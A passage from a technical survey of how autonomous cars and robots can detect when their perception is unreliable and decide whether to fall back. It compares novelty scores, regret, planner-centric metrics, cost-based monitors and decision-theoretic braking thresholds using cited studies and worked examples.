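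Another way to limit the damage is to redraw only the parts of the image that do not matter to the task. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (2024) does this for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A vision-language model identifies the irrelevant regions, and the system checks which of them influence the robot's output. It then changes only those regions, by recolouring backgrounds or painting over objects. This method would be ideal for a black ceiling. It would leave a cone in the image unless the vision-language model wrongly listed the cone as irrelevant, in which case the system might remove it.

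### Keeping the codes and skipping the pictures

The predictor can also use the hidden variables directly, without decoding them into an image. Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Improving Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Aerial Navigation* with a simulated drone flying through a circuit of gates. A VAE encodes the camera image, and several samples of the hidden variables z go to an ensemble of five control networks. The drone could pass at most 32 gates, and the researchers moved the gates increasingly far from their usual positions across the tests.

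| Controller | Usual positions | Moderate shifts | Large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 32 | 12 | 7 |
| Ensemble, 1 sample of z | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| Ensemble, 3 samples | 32 | 20 | 13 |
| Ensemble, 5 samples | 32 | 20 | 17 |

On the hardest track, the ensemble accounts for three of the ten additional gates and the extra samples for seven. This supports carrying the encoder's uncertainty through to the decision. However, the gates were familiar objects in new places, so the test provides little evidence about new objects. Arnez and colleagues also used the samples to improve steering, not to decide when to stop. Skipping the decoder saves computation, but an obstacle is lost whether the code omits it or the decoder erases it. The control networks also have to learn from this encoder's codes, whereas McAllister's method works with any predictor that accepts images.

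Recent robots often plan with a world model, a network that predicts how a compressed representation of the scene will change. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that safety checks built on such a model can confidently classify a dangerous unfamiliar situation as safe. To prevent this on a robot arm, they treat high epistemic uncertainty in the world model as a possible hazard. They set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to limit how often familiar situations exceed it. The robot then avoids actions whose consequences the model cannot predict, instead of asking for help after the camera has recorded something strange.

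*Dreaming the Unseen* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that temporarily ignores unfamiliar images instead of redrawing them. When the observed scene differs too much from the one predicted by its world model, the robot acts on its predictions until the two match again. It succeeded in 73.8% of simulated manipulation tasks under unfamiliar disturbances, and in 76.7% of real trials when it relied on predictions alone after the start. This approach may be reasonable when the camera is faulty and the surroundings don't move. On a road, the mismatch may come from a pedestrian who has just stepped out, and a car that ignored its camera at that moment would keep driving as if the street were empty.

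## Uncertainty that could change the driving decision

Saliency maps and redrawn images show only indirectly whether a visual change matters for driving. Decision theory offers a direct test, based on the actions available to the car and the consequences of each. An uncertainty is relevant if resolving it could change which action is best.

### When the car should brake

Let s be the state of the road, for instance whether an obstacle is in the way, and let C(a, s) be the cost of action a in that state. The car does not know s, only the probability p(s) of each possibility. The expected cost of an action is its average over the states,

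E[C(a, s)] = Σ p(s) · C(a, s)

and the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose that braking has a loss of 1 whatever is on the road, hitting an obstacle has a loss of 100, and driving along a clear road has a loss of 0. If the probability of an obstacle is p, driving on has an expected loss of 100p, so the car should brake when p exceeds 0.01. These values are invented, and the next section deals with the actual losses from stopping in traffic. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the braking loss to the collision loss. If a collision had a loss of 1,000, the car should brake when p exceeds 0.001.

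Now suppose that the car could learn the true state before acting. The value of perfect information is the amount by which this would lower the expected cost:

VPI = min over a of E[C(a, s)] − E[min over a of C(a, s)]

The first term is the expected cost of the best action under uncertainty. The second is the average cost for a car that always knows the state and chooses accordingly. In the example, the informed car brakes only when there is an obstacle, so its average cost is p, and the value of information is min(1, 100p) − p. The table compares this value with the entropy of the car's belief about the obstacle, the usual measure of predictive uncertainty.

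| Probability of an obstacle | Best action | Expected cost | Cost with perfect information | Value of information | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Drive on | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | Either | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | Brake | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | Brake | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | Brake | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 |

Entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5, but the value of information is highest at 0.01, where the two actions are equally good. The value of information is almost the same at 0.005 and 0.5, although the entropy differs by a factor of about 20. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.4 bits would raise an alarm only in the last three rows, where the car should brake anyway. It would raise no alarm in the first row, where the car drives on and hits something once in 200 times.

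More information would prevent collisions in the 0.005 row and unnecessary stops in the 0.5 row, so a high value of information is not by itself a reason to fall back. The value of information is the largest loss the car should accept to find out more, for example by waiting for another image, using a second sensor or asking a human.

Real information is imperfect, so it can be worthless even when the car is very uncertain. Suppose a second sensor detects 90% of obstacles and gives a false alarm on 5% of clear roads. At a prior probability of 0.01, an alarm raises the probability to 0.15 and no alarm lowers it to 0.001, so the car brakes if there is an alarm and drives on if there isn't. The expected cost falls from 1 to 0.16. At a prior probability of 0.5, no alarm lowers the probability only to about 0.1, still far above the braking threshold. The car brakes whether or not there is an alarm,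 so the sensor has no value for this decision, even though it removes most of the entropy.

### Regret, the same measure in hindsight

Regret is the loss from the action the car took minus the loss from the action that would have been best, given what turned out to be true. If the car drives on, its regret is 100 − 1 = 99 when there is an obstacle and 0 when the road is clear. At an obstacle probability of 0.005, the expected regret of driving on is 0.005 × 99 = 0.495, which equals the value of perfect information. The two are always equal for the action with the lowest expected loss, so recorded regret measures the loss that the missing information actually caused.

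*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) uses regret to find the errors of a trajectory predictor that harmed a robot's decisions. A trajectory predictor is a network that forecasts where other road users will go. In one example, it wrongly predicts that parked cars will turn, which doesn't affect the robot car. In another, it wrongly predicts that a stranded truck will move off, and the robot car collides with the truck. In a third, it wrongly predicts that nearby cars will change lanes, and the robot car drives inefficiently. A measure of prediction accuracy would count all three as failures, but only the last two have regret.

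Raw regret is hard to compare between situations. It was 11.4 for the collision in the truck example and 11.7 for a sharp swerve at an intersection, although the collision was clearly the worse decision. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert rewards into probabilities. A plan with reward R gets a probability proportional to exp(R), and the new regret is the probability of the best plan minus that of the plan the car followed. This gives 0.56 for the truck and 0.34 for the intersection. Using probabilities also extends regret to planners that generate plans by probability and have no reward function.

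A weakness of the conversion is that a plan's regret depends on which other plans the planner considers, because the probabilities of all candidate plans must add up to 1. If one good plan has a reward of 5 and one bad plan has a reward of 0, following the bad one gives a regret of 0.99. If the planner considers ten equally good plans instead of one, the same mistake gives a regret of only 0.10. Scores are therefore comparable only if the planner produces its candidates in a similar way each time.

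In a test with 96 simulated 20-second drives, retraining the predictor on only the 23% of the data with high regret was competitive with retraining on all of it. This is good evidence that most prediction errors have little effect on driving. But computing regret requires knowing what the other road users did, so engineers can use it to choose training data, while the car can't use it to decide when to fall back.

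### Scoring perception errors by their effect on the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, apply a similar idea to object detectors. Standard scores penalise missing a distant parked car as much as missing a car braking just ahead. The paper's metric instead measures how much the detector's errors change the driving plan.

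They first trained a planner on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. It receives a map and the objects from the last two seconds, seen from above, and gives a probability for every square of 30 by 30 centimetres in which the car could be at each of several moments over the next four seconds. They then run the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output. The score, called planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

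PKL = Σ KL( p(position | true objects) ‖ p(position | detected objects) )

summed over the future moments. It is 0 for a perfect detector.

As a simplified example, suppose the planner chooses only between continuing and stopping, and continues with probability 0.9 when given the true objects. If the detector makes a single false detection of a car in front, this probability falls to 0.1, and the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 ≈ 1.76. If the single false detection is instead of a car in a car park, and the probability falls only to 0.88, the divergence is about 0.002.

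The planner learned which objects matter without anyone specifying them. When Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene, PKL was higher if the missing vehicles were close or fast, while a standard score stayed about the same. They also showed people pairs of flawed detections for 75 scenes in which the two scores gave opposite rankings of which detection was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, people chose the one PKL ranked as more dangerous. Some comments suggested that respondents had misunderstood the task, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

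PKL measures how much a plan changes, not how much worse the change makes it. If two ways round a stationary van are equally good, an error that makes the planner switch between them raises PKL but does no harm. PKL is also a KL divergence, and *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids these because they assume that the controller or the data are substantially random. For a planner that always chooses one exact path, the divergence is 0 if the path stays the same and infinite if it moves by a centimetre.

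*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) adds that any score of this kind depends on the planner, so engineers have to verify the planner first and can compare only scores that come from the same planner. Philion and colleagues' planner was far from perfect, since its most probable position was on average 1.27 metres from the true one.

Like regret, PKL requires ground truth, in this case the true objects in the scene. A car on the road therefore cannot compute it, but a manufacturer can use it to choose between perception models before the car goes on sale.

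### When events turn out costlier than predicted

A car can, however, compare what it predicted a moment ago with what it observes now. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a monitor that uses this comparison to measure how prediction errors change the planning cost, rather than how far off the predicted positions were. If another car was expected to stay in its lane but turns into the automated car's path, the cost rises and the monitor should raise an alarm. If the other car turns away, the prediction was just as wrong, but the cost falls and no alarm is needed.

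The predictor supplies M possible futures, and the planner's cost function gives each one a cost for every coming time step. When each step arrives, the monitor computes the cost of what actually happened and raises an alarm if it is higher than nearly all of the M predicted costs. Suppose an anomaly is a cost in the top 5% of the predicted distribution, and the monitor raises an alarm only if the actual cost exceeds every predicted cost. A false alarm is then possible only if none of the samples fell in that top 5%. With 59 samples, the probability is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Engineers can therefore set the monitor without any examples of failure.

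The analysis gives a strong guarantee for either false alarms or missed anomalies, but not both, because the two limits add up to 1. The guarantee about misses covers only costs in the top 5%, which may not match what people consider a failure. In the test, a monitor set to miss at most 5% of anomalies missed 13.9% of human-labelled failures.

The test used 2,568 short stretches of driving from nuPlan, a driving dataset with simulated traffic that reacts to the car. A person labelled 3.5% of them as prediction failures relevant to the task, without looking at the costs. The false alarm and miss rates below use the threshold that worked best on these same data, so they are somewhat optimistic.

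| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the real cost among predicted costs | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Partial cost-degradation test | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Uniform cost-degradation test | 0.912 | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Possible collision if others behave as badly as they can | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Likelihood of the observed movement | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

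The first three monitors all detect unexpected costs, and all three did well, so using costs seems to matter more than the exact statistical rule. The last, the likelihood monitor, scores how improbable a road user's movement is, and it did by far the worst. The difference was even clearer in collision-free recordings of human drivers, where the likelihood monitor raised an alarm in 58.5% of the stretches and the cost-rank monitor did so in 5.4% or 6.4%, depending on its setting.

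These results count strongly against the third premise for trajectory prediction, where unusual behaviour by other road users is common and usually harmless. Failures occur in only 3.5% of the stretches, so even the better monitor's error rates imply about five false alarms for every two correct ones. This monitor also reacts only once the cost has risen, though that can happen before a collision because the cost includes the time to collision and the distance to others.

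### Disagreement between plans

Uncertainty can also be brought closer to the decision by measuring it on the plan. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained an ensemble of networks to imitate an expert driver. Each network k gives a plan y a log-likelihood, log q(y | x, k), which measures how plausible it is that the expert would follow that plan after the observation x. The warning signal is the variance of this log-likelihood across the networks.

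The ensemble can also change the choice of plan. Take three networks and two plans for a roundabout, with invented log-likelihoods:

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across on the left | −1 | −2 | −12 | −5 | −12 | 24.7 |
| Slow down and keep right | −4 | −4 | −5 | −4.3 | −5 | 0.2 |

A car that used only the first network would cut across. One that maximises the average or the worst value across the networks keeps right, and the networks largely agree about that plan. It can therefore drive on without a fallback, although the scene is unfamiliar and the networks disagree strongly about one of the alternatives.

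Filos and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator, using a training town with no roundabouts, hills or turns at unusual angles. The table gives the share of drives that reached the destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

| Driving method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with the true state of the world | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Single plan-likelihood network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
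| Ensemble, most optimistic network | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, most pessimistic network | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Taking disagreement into account helped on all three kinds of road, although the results for turns and hills have standard errors of up to 14 points. Most drives through roundabouts still failed. Not all failures come from perception. The driver in the first row received the true state from the simulator, so it made no perception errors, but it still could not handle new road layouts.

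The test of the warning signal used 50 crashes for each method and examined the signal four seconds before each crash. The variance across networks was a useful warning, but the single network's negative log-likelihood for its own plan was not. Each signal was tested only on its own method's crashes, so the two were not compared on the same crashes. One version of the system asks an expert to drive when the variance is too high and learns from the demonstration, but it may forget earlier skills as it does so.

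Disagreement between networks about a plan is more relevant to the driving decision than image novelty, since a black ceiling does not affect the disagreement if every network's assessment of the plan stays the same. But the variance in those assessments does not measure the value of information. If three networks give a plan log-likelihoods of −1, −5 and −9 but all rank it above every alternative, the variance is high, yet learning which network is right would not change the plan. All three could also agree on a plan because none of them learned to recognise a danger, in which case the variance is low even though learning of the danger could change the plan.

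### Detecting a shift from the costs it causes

In the strictest version of this approach, the engineer ignores the images altogether and asks whether the robot is performing worse than it should. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, train a control network together with an upper bound on its average cost. Costs run from 0 to 1. The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a learned system can do on new cases from its training distribution than on the training cases themselves. It has the form

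B = average training cost + √R

and holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The margin √R shrinks with more training environments and grows if training moves the network far from its starting distribution. With 10,000 environments and δ = 0.01, it is at least 0.033.

The robot then tries n new environments. If its average cost there is C′, the detector reports a harmful shift when

C′ − √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n) > B

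where the square root allows for bad luck in a small sample. The probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′. Suppose the bound is 0.1 and a failure costs 1. With n = 10, δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04, the average cost has to exceed 0.50, so the robot must fail in six of the ten environments before the detector reports a shift. A mirror-image test can establish that the new environments are no harder than the old ones. When neither test succeeds, the answer is "unknown".

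As a result, the detector rarely flags harmless changes. In a simulation, a drone trained among randomly placed obstacles flew through fields with exactly four obstacles, and its average cost was almost the same as before. The detector flagged a shift in 0.1% of the sets of test environments, while two common OOD scores based on the control network's outputs flagged one in 100% and 98.6%. Those scores correctly detected a change in distribution, but the change had little effect on the drone's performance.

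The detector can also find harmful changes that don't appear in images. When Farid and colleagues used a fan to create wind of up to about five metres per second, the drone performed worse and the detector reported a shift. The drone's depth images do not show wind, so a novelty score computed from them could not have detected it. However, when the real drone flew through fields with narrower gaps, ten trials were not enough to confirm a shift at the 95% level.

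For a car, the obvious drawback is that it has to perform badly before the method can detect a problem, though it need not crash. The drone's cost rises when it passes within half a metre of an obstacle, and a manufacturer could count near misses in the same way. The method might then suit a trial fleet in a new city, where engineers need to know after a few hundred journeys whether the system is still performing as expected. It cannot warn a car about the cone in front of it, because the result applies to the average over a set of environments, not to a single image. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs to avoid the need for failures, but the guarantee would then depend on how accurate the predictions are in unfamiliar places.

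### Judging the whole system

Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers should judge unfamiliar inputs by their effect on the whole robot, not on a single network. In one of their examples, a delivery drone fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar species and a nearby tree. Only missing the tree is likely to cause a collision. They call for "goal-oriented" measures of uncertainty, which follow an error through planning and control to its consequences.

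The consequences of a perception error also depend on what the rest of the system is doing. Driving more slowly, for example, makes some errors tolerable without improving perception. At high speed, missing an obstacle in a single image can make a collision unavoidable, while a slower drone has several more images in which to detect it. In the braking calculation, if the harm from a collision grows with the square of the speed, halving the speed lowers it from 100 to 25, and the car needs to brake only when the probability of an obstacle exceeds 0.04.

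A vision network's errors tend to come in runs because it learned from shuffled images of many journeys but encounters one kind of weather for a whole journey. A monitor has to distinguish an isolated miss, which the next image corrects, from a lasting failure. Sinha and colleagues ask how many misses in a row would cause an accident and how a robot could predict this in time to act. The answer depends on braking distance and the available fallback, so engineers have to design the monitor and the fallback together.

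A system can also reduce its exposure to unfamiliar inputs. The drone can avoid aggressive manoeuvres for which it has little data, and a car can choose a route or speed for which its perception has worked well. This is an advantage of the system-level view over a monitor that only accepts or rejects images. However, more has to be checked, and Sinha and colleagues consider safety guarantees practically unattainable without restrictive assumptions.

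### Language models as judges, and world models as filters

Vision-language models can judge consequences without anyone specifying a loss for every situation. The 2025 and 2026 designs described earlier use them at different points. The ship monitor filters for relevance before it measures novelty, whereas Adejumo and colleagues judge the car's action. Judging the action is much closer to the value of information, because an oddity does not matter if the scene requires the action the car has already chosen.

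Their results also show why such a judge should probably not run continuously. It caught 77% of inappropriate actions and wrongly rejected 12% of appropriate ones. If one action in a hundred is inappropriate, these rates imply about 15 false alarms for each correct one. If a first monitor that needs little compute selected situations in which one action in five is inappropriate, 62% of the judge's alarms would be correct at the same error rates. However, the judge would never evaluate the failures that the first monitor misses.

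Delay is a further problem. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 14 metres in one second, so if the language model needs a second to answer, the car must already be doing something safe while it waits. Indukuri and colleagues also found that several models mistake the unusual for the dangerous. A language model that does this makes the same error as a novelty score but uses more computation.

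With a world model, a driving system can take uncertainty into account when choosing an action. The safety filter of Seo and colleagues avoids actions whose consequences it cannot predict, so an unfamiliar object on the left rules out turning left but not driving straight on. This is more useful than a score for the whole image, which is the same for both manoeuvres.

A filter that treats unpredictable situations as hazardous still doesn't weigh the expected cost of driving on against the cost of braking. In the braking example, it sets the probability of an obstacle to 1 whenever the world model is uncertain. If only one in 200 unpredictable situations contains an obstacle, driving on has an expected cost of 0.5, but the filter brakes anyway, at a cost of 1. The filter may also stop the car in a corridor with a black ceiling if the world model has never learned to predict such corridors.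 This caution makes more sense for a robot arm, which can often switch to another movement with little loss, than for a car in a single lane.

### Hazards missing from the representation

Every method that measures effects on the task needs a representation of the task and can miss hazards that the representation leaves out. This is the best argument for keeping a novelty score.

The planner of Philion and colleagues cannot respond to a deep hole in the road. It receives three map layers, which mark pedestrian crossings, walkways and car parks, along with boxes for labelled objects such as cars, pedestrians and barriers. None of these can represent a hole, so the planner makes the same plan whether or not the hole is there, and the measured effect on the plan is zero. A planner-centred score therefore shares a limitation with saliency maps, which stay blank where the steering network has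 learned nothing.

| Method | What it compares | Probable response to the hole |
|---|---|---|
| Planner-centred score | Plans from labelled and from detected objects | None, because the labels have no holes |
| Cost-rank monitor | Predicted cost and cost of the perceived scene | None while the perceived road looks clear |
| Plan disagreement | Several networks' views of one plan | An alarm only if the sensor data affect the networks differently |
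| Performance bound | Guaranteed and measured average cost | An alarm after several cars have hit such holes |
| Novelty score | The image and the training images | Possibly an alarm before the car reaches the hole |

The value of information has the same limitation when the car calculates it from its perception model's probabilities, because the formula, though correct, can't reveal that a probability is wrong. If the model gives an unfamiliar obstacle a probability of 0.0001, the calculated value is about 0.01, and looking again hardly seems worthwhile. But if the true frequency of obstacles in such scenes is 0.2, driving on has an expected loss of 20.

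A novelty score can help because it depends on the image and not on the planner's list of objects. This only helps if the score responds to the hazard, and scores based on pixel errors or likelihoods often don't. This is a reason to use a signal that is independent of the object list and responds to many kinds of hazard. A good novelty score is one such signal, though a laser scanner or a road-surface sensor might be better for detecting holes.

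### Combining novelty with consequences

Engineers could use both signals, but the result depends on how they combine them. If the car falls back only when the image is novel and the task monitor also predicts harm, it would pass under the black ceiling, but a task monitor that cannot represent the hole would block the correct alarm about it. Falling back when either monitor raises an alarm can catch the hole, but it keeps every false alarm from both.

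Farid and colleagues measured this trade-off in their 2022 test by combining the cost-rank monitor with the two cost-degradation tests and the worst-case collision check, all from the table. They did not include a novelty score.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-rank monitor alone | 4.2% | 13.9% |
| Alarm if any of the four raises one | 15.2% | 8.7% |
| Alarm only if all four raise one | 1.5% | 61.6% |

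In 1,000 stretches of driving, 3.5% of which contain failures, the "any" rule catches about two more failures than the single monitor and causes about 106 more false alarms. If collisions and false alarms are weighted as in the braking example, the "any" rule is the better choice only if at least about 60% of the extra failures it catches would otherwise have ended in a collision. The "all" rule misses most failures, so it is hard to defend as the only safeguard.

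A better combination uses the novelty score to update the probability of a hazard, then compares that probability with a braking threshold based on the harm of each kind of error. In tests by Keser and colleagues, a monitor with features from Grounding DINO flagged 84% of images with real obstacles and 5% of familiar images. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 84/5, or about 17. If one image in 10,000 contains a hazard that the perception model misses, the probability of such a hazard after an alarm is about 0.0017, well below the braking threshold of 0.01. If one image in 1,000 contains one, the probability after an alarm is about 0.017, and the car should brake.

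Even the weaker evidence can change what the car does if the car has a milder option than braking. Suppose slowing slightly incurs a loss of 0.05 and halves the expected loss from a collision. The table shows the expected losses for the rarer hazard.

| Action | Before the novelty alarm | After the novelty alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Slow down a little | 0.055 | 0.13 |
| Brake | 1 | 1 |

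The alarm makes slowing down the best action, although braking would still be an overreaction. It also raises the value of perfect information from 0.01 to 0.13, so a quick check with another sensor may become worthwhile. A predicted collision, by contrast, can justify braking immediately, whether or not the image is novel.

The calculation depends on how often the novelty score raises an alarm when there is no hazard, which varies with the surroundings. In light synthetic fog, the same Grounding DINO monitor flagged 64% of images. If it flags 90% of foggy images that contain an obstacle, an alarm in fog multiplies the odds of an obstacle by only 1.4 and should hardly affect the car's speed. Fog itself can justify slowing down, but a separate fog detector would identify it more clearly.

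A change in this rate may also be why McAllister and colleagues' thresholds for combining NLL with a collision predictor stopped working in a new building. A car that weighed the alarm by its likelihood ratio would need to re-estimate that ratio in each new environment. The false alarm rate is the easier of the ratio's two terms to estimate, because even an uneventful drive produces thousands of images without a hazard.

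## The trade-off between safety and autonomous driving

Even when a perception model is probably wrong about something important, falling back can be worse than driving on. The fallback may come too late to prevent a crash, or it may put someone else in danger. To test the fourth premise, engineers need to know how likely a crash is, how often the fallback would prevent one and what harm it does.

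### Crashes averted against autonomy rate

McAllister and colleagues compare monitors by plotting the share of crashes averted against the autonomy rate. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. If the threshold is so low that the monitor rejects every image, the car averts all crashes but never drives itself. If it is so high that the monitor accepts every image, the car always drives itself and averts none.

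In an invented example, two monitors score every moment of a drive. For both monitors, the scores of safe and dangerous moments follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the weaker monitor scores dangerous moments one unit higher than safe ones, and the stronger monitor scores them two units higher. Dangerous moments are so rare that nearly all fallbacks are false alarms, so the autonomy rate is 1 minus the false positive rate. The table shows the share of crashes averted, assuming every fallback works.

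| Autonomy rate | Stopping at random | Weaker monitor | Stronger monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 80% | 20% | 56% | 88% |
| 90% | 10% | 39% | 76% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% | 37% |

Lowering a monitor's threshold prevents more crashes, but the car drives itself less. Raising β has the same effect in McAllister's rule, which calls for help when μ − βσ falls below two seconds. The single network does not output σ, so McAllister et al. instead varied a safety margin, in seconds, that was the same for every input.

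Adjusting the threshold cannot give a weaker monitor the same trade-off between safety and autonomous driving as a stronger one. The monitor's score ranks the moments of a drive from least to most alarming, and the threshold only determines which of them trigger a fallback. Taking the logarithm of the score or converting it into a probability leaves the ranking, and therefore the trade-off curve, unchanged. To rank dangerous moments above safe ones that previously scored higher, the monitor needs a better signal, such as one that includes the planned action or a second sensor.

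A more effective fallback also raises the share of crashes averted. The plot doesn't show this effect because McAllister and colleagues assume that every intervention succeeds. If the fallback prevented only 80% of the crashes in which it intervened, the stronger monitor would avert 61% of all crashes at 90% autonomy instead of 76%.

### When falling back is worth its cost

Let p be the probability of a crash if the car drives on, and C the cost of that crash. The fallback prevents the crash with probability e and has a cost K of its own, which includes delay, obstruction and the expected harm from any new hazard it creates. Driving on has an expected cost of pC, and falling back has an expected cost of p(1 − e)C + K. Falling back is better when

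p > K / (eC)

The braking example in the previous section is the special case with e = 1, K = 1 and C = 100, which gave a threshold of 1%. The next table keeps C at 100 and uses invented values for four fallbacks.

| Fallback | Chance of preventing the crash, e | Own cost, K | Better than driving on if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down slightly | 50% | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| Stop in a quiet street | 90% | 1 | 1.1% |
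| Ask a driver to take over within two seconds | 40% | 0.5 | 1.3% |
| Stop in a fast lane | 90% | 5 | 5.6% |

In the quiet street, slowing down is the best action when p is between 0.1% and about 2.4%, and stopping is best when p is higher. A p of 3% therefore justifies stopping in the quiet street, but not in the fast lane, where another car may hit the stopped car from behind.

By this rule, the fourth premise is too simple. Under that premise, the car should fall back when the perception model is "probably wrong" about something relevant, but p is the probability of a crash, not of an error. If the model has a 60% chance of being wrong and one such error in a thousand leads to a crash, p is 0.06% and the car should drive on. But a 2% chance that the model has missed a pedestrian straight ahead can justify a fallback, even though the model is probably right.

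The rule also determines the best point on a monitor's curve. If a share π of moments would end in a crash, the best threshold is where the slope of the true positive rate against the false positive rate equals

((1 − π) / π) · K / (eC − K)

If the fallback is a stop in a quiet street and one moment in 1,000 is dangerous, this slope is about 11. The stronger monitor should trigger the fallback 1.4% of the time, which catches 42% of dangerous moments. If only one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, the slope is 112, and the monitor should trigger the fallback 0.04% of the time, which catches 9%. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous moments, but the extra stops would do more harm than the crashes they prevented.

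### Why nearly all alarms are false

Suppose a camera records 10 images a second and the monitor has a false positive rate of 1% per image. In an hour it scores 36,000 images and raises 360 false alarms. If each alarm stopped the car for ten seconds, the stops would add up to an hour.

Suppose that 20 dangerous images occur in 100 hours of driving and the monitor catches 77% of them, or about 15. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also raises 36,000 false alarms, so only about 0.04% of its alarms are correct, or one in 2,300. The 77% is the detection rate of SelfOracle, a crash predictor built by Stocco, Weiss and colleagues. They measured it with a false alarm rate of 4.6% in sunshine, so combining it with a 1% rate favors the monitor. A higher detection rate would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught all 20 images, only 0.06% of its alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms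 to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about four in a million.

This calculation treats every image as a separate event, but successive images are nearly identical, so alarms come in runs. If each run lasts three seconds, the 360 false alarms an hour form 12 episodes. The 20 dangerous images may likewise be a single event that lasts two seconds. In 100 hours the monitor then raises 1,200 false alarms and at most one correct one, so still less than 0.1% of alarms are correct. Grouping the images reduces the number of stops by a factor of 30 but hardly changes the probability that an alarm is correct.

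Smoothing the score over time has less effect than one might expect, for the same reason. Suppose the car falls back only after five alarming images in a row. If the images were independent, a false alarm would need five coincidences, with a probability of 0.01⁵, and would occur about once in 30 years of non-stop driving. If false alarms last three seconds, the requirement removes none of them. Averaging has the same weakness. If single scores have a standard deviation σ and any two scores have a correlation ρ, the average of k scores has a standard deviation of

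σ · √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

With k = 10, this is 0.32σ for independent images but 0.95σ for images with a correlation of 0.9. Smoothing helps with a reflection that lasts for one image but does little about a black ceiling that stays in view.

SelfOracle's evaluation avoided part of the problem by counting windows of about three seconds instead of single images. It also ignored false alarms that closely followed another, since the car would already have started to recover. In sunny weather, SelfOracle's two settings raised false alarms in 4.6% and 0.2% of windows. With about 1,200 windows in an hour, that would be roughly 55 and 2.4 false alarms an hour. In the changed weather, 28% of alarms at the more sensitive setting were correct, but about one window in 17 preceded a crash. If only one window in 100 hours preceded a crash, about 0.2% of alarms at the less sensitive setting, which caught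 56% of crashes, would be correct.

Whether such a monitor is useful depends on how the car responds to an alarm. In the invented table above, a probability of 0.04% doesn't justify even slowing down. It could justify a check with another sensor. If that check prevented half of the crashes at a cost of 0.01, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.02%.

### Choosing a threshold before the threat is known

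Engineers choose a threshold using images whose outcomes they know, but those images may differ from what the car encounters later. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. They built 24 model-scope monitors, which should reject whatever an image classifier gets wrong, and tested each against nine threats. These were new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks, the same kinds that Guérin and colleagues used.

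The experiment compared four sets of images for choosing the threshold. The first contained only familiar images, including some that the classifier gets wrong. The second added examples of the threat that the monitor would later face. The third instead added examples of the eight other threats, and the fourth added examples of all nine.

The choice also requires a criterion. F1, a common one, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Used without correction, it chose a threshold that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 cases. This happened because some sets contained many more wrong outputs than right ones, or the reverse. Dang and colleagues therefore tried F1 on rebalanced sets, and they also tried the g-mean,

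g = √(recall × specificity)

where specificity is the share of correct outputs that the monitor accepts. Rejecting everything gives a specificity of 0, so the g-mean never favours it.

Thresholds worked best when the engineers had examples of the threat to come. Without them, the best option was to set the threshold on familiar images alone, using the g-mean. Adding examples of the eight other threats did not help, even with the criterion that suited them better, and it made thresholds worse when the set already had examples of the right threat. In a case that Dang and colleagues examined closely, the added images ranged from strange ones that the classifier still got right to almost invisible alterations that it got wrong. The scores of correct and wrong outputs therefore spread out and overlapped, which pushed the threshold too low with one criterion and too high with the other.

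An engineer who collects assorted anomalies from the internet may therefore end up with a worse threshold than one who uses only ordinary driving images. The tests ranked the methods across 216 combinations of monitor and threat, so they show which method tends to do better but not by how much. They also used small photographs and images of house numbers, not driving images.

The g-mean is a questionable target for a car because it gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, however rare or serious they are. For the stronger monitor in the invented example, the g-mean is highest when the car falls back 16% of the time, while the cost rule recommended 1.4%. A more common rule accepts 95% of correct outputs. In these tests, it balanced missed errors and false alarms less well than the g-mean but rejected fewer correct outputs. Even a 5% false alarm rate, however, is far too high for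 a camera that records ten images a second.

### The detection rate that nobody can measure

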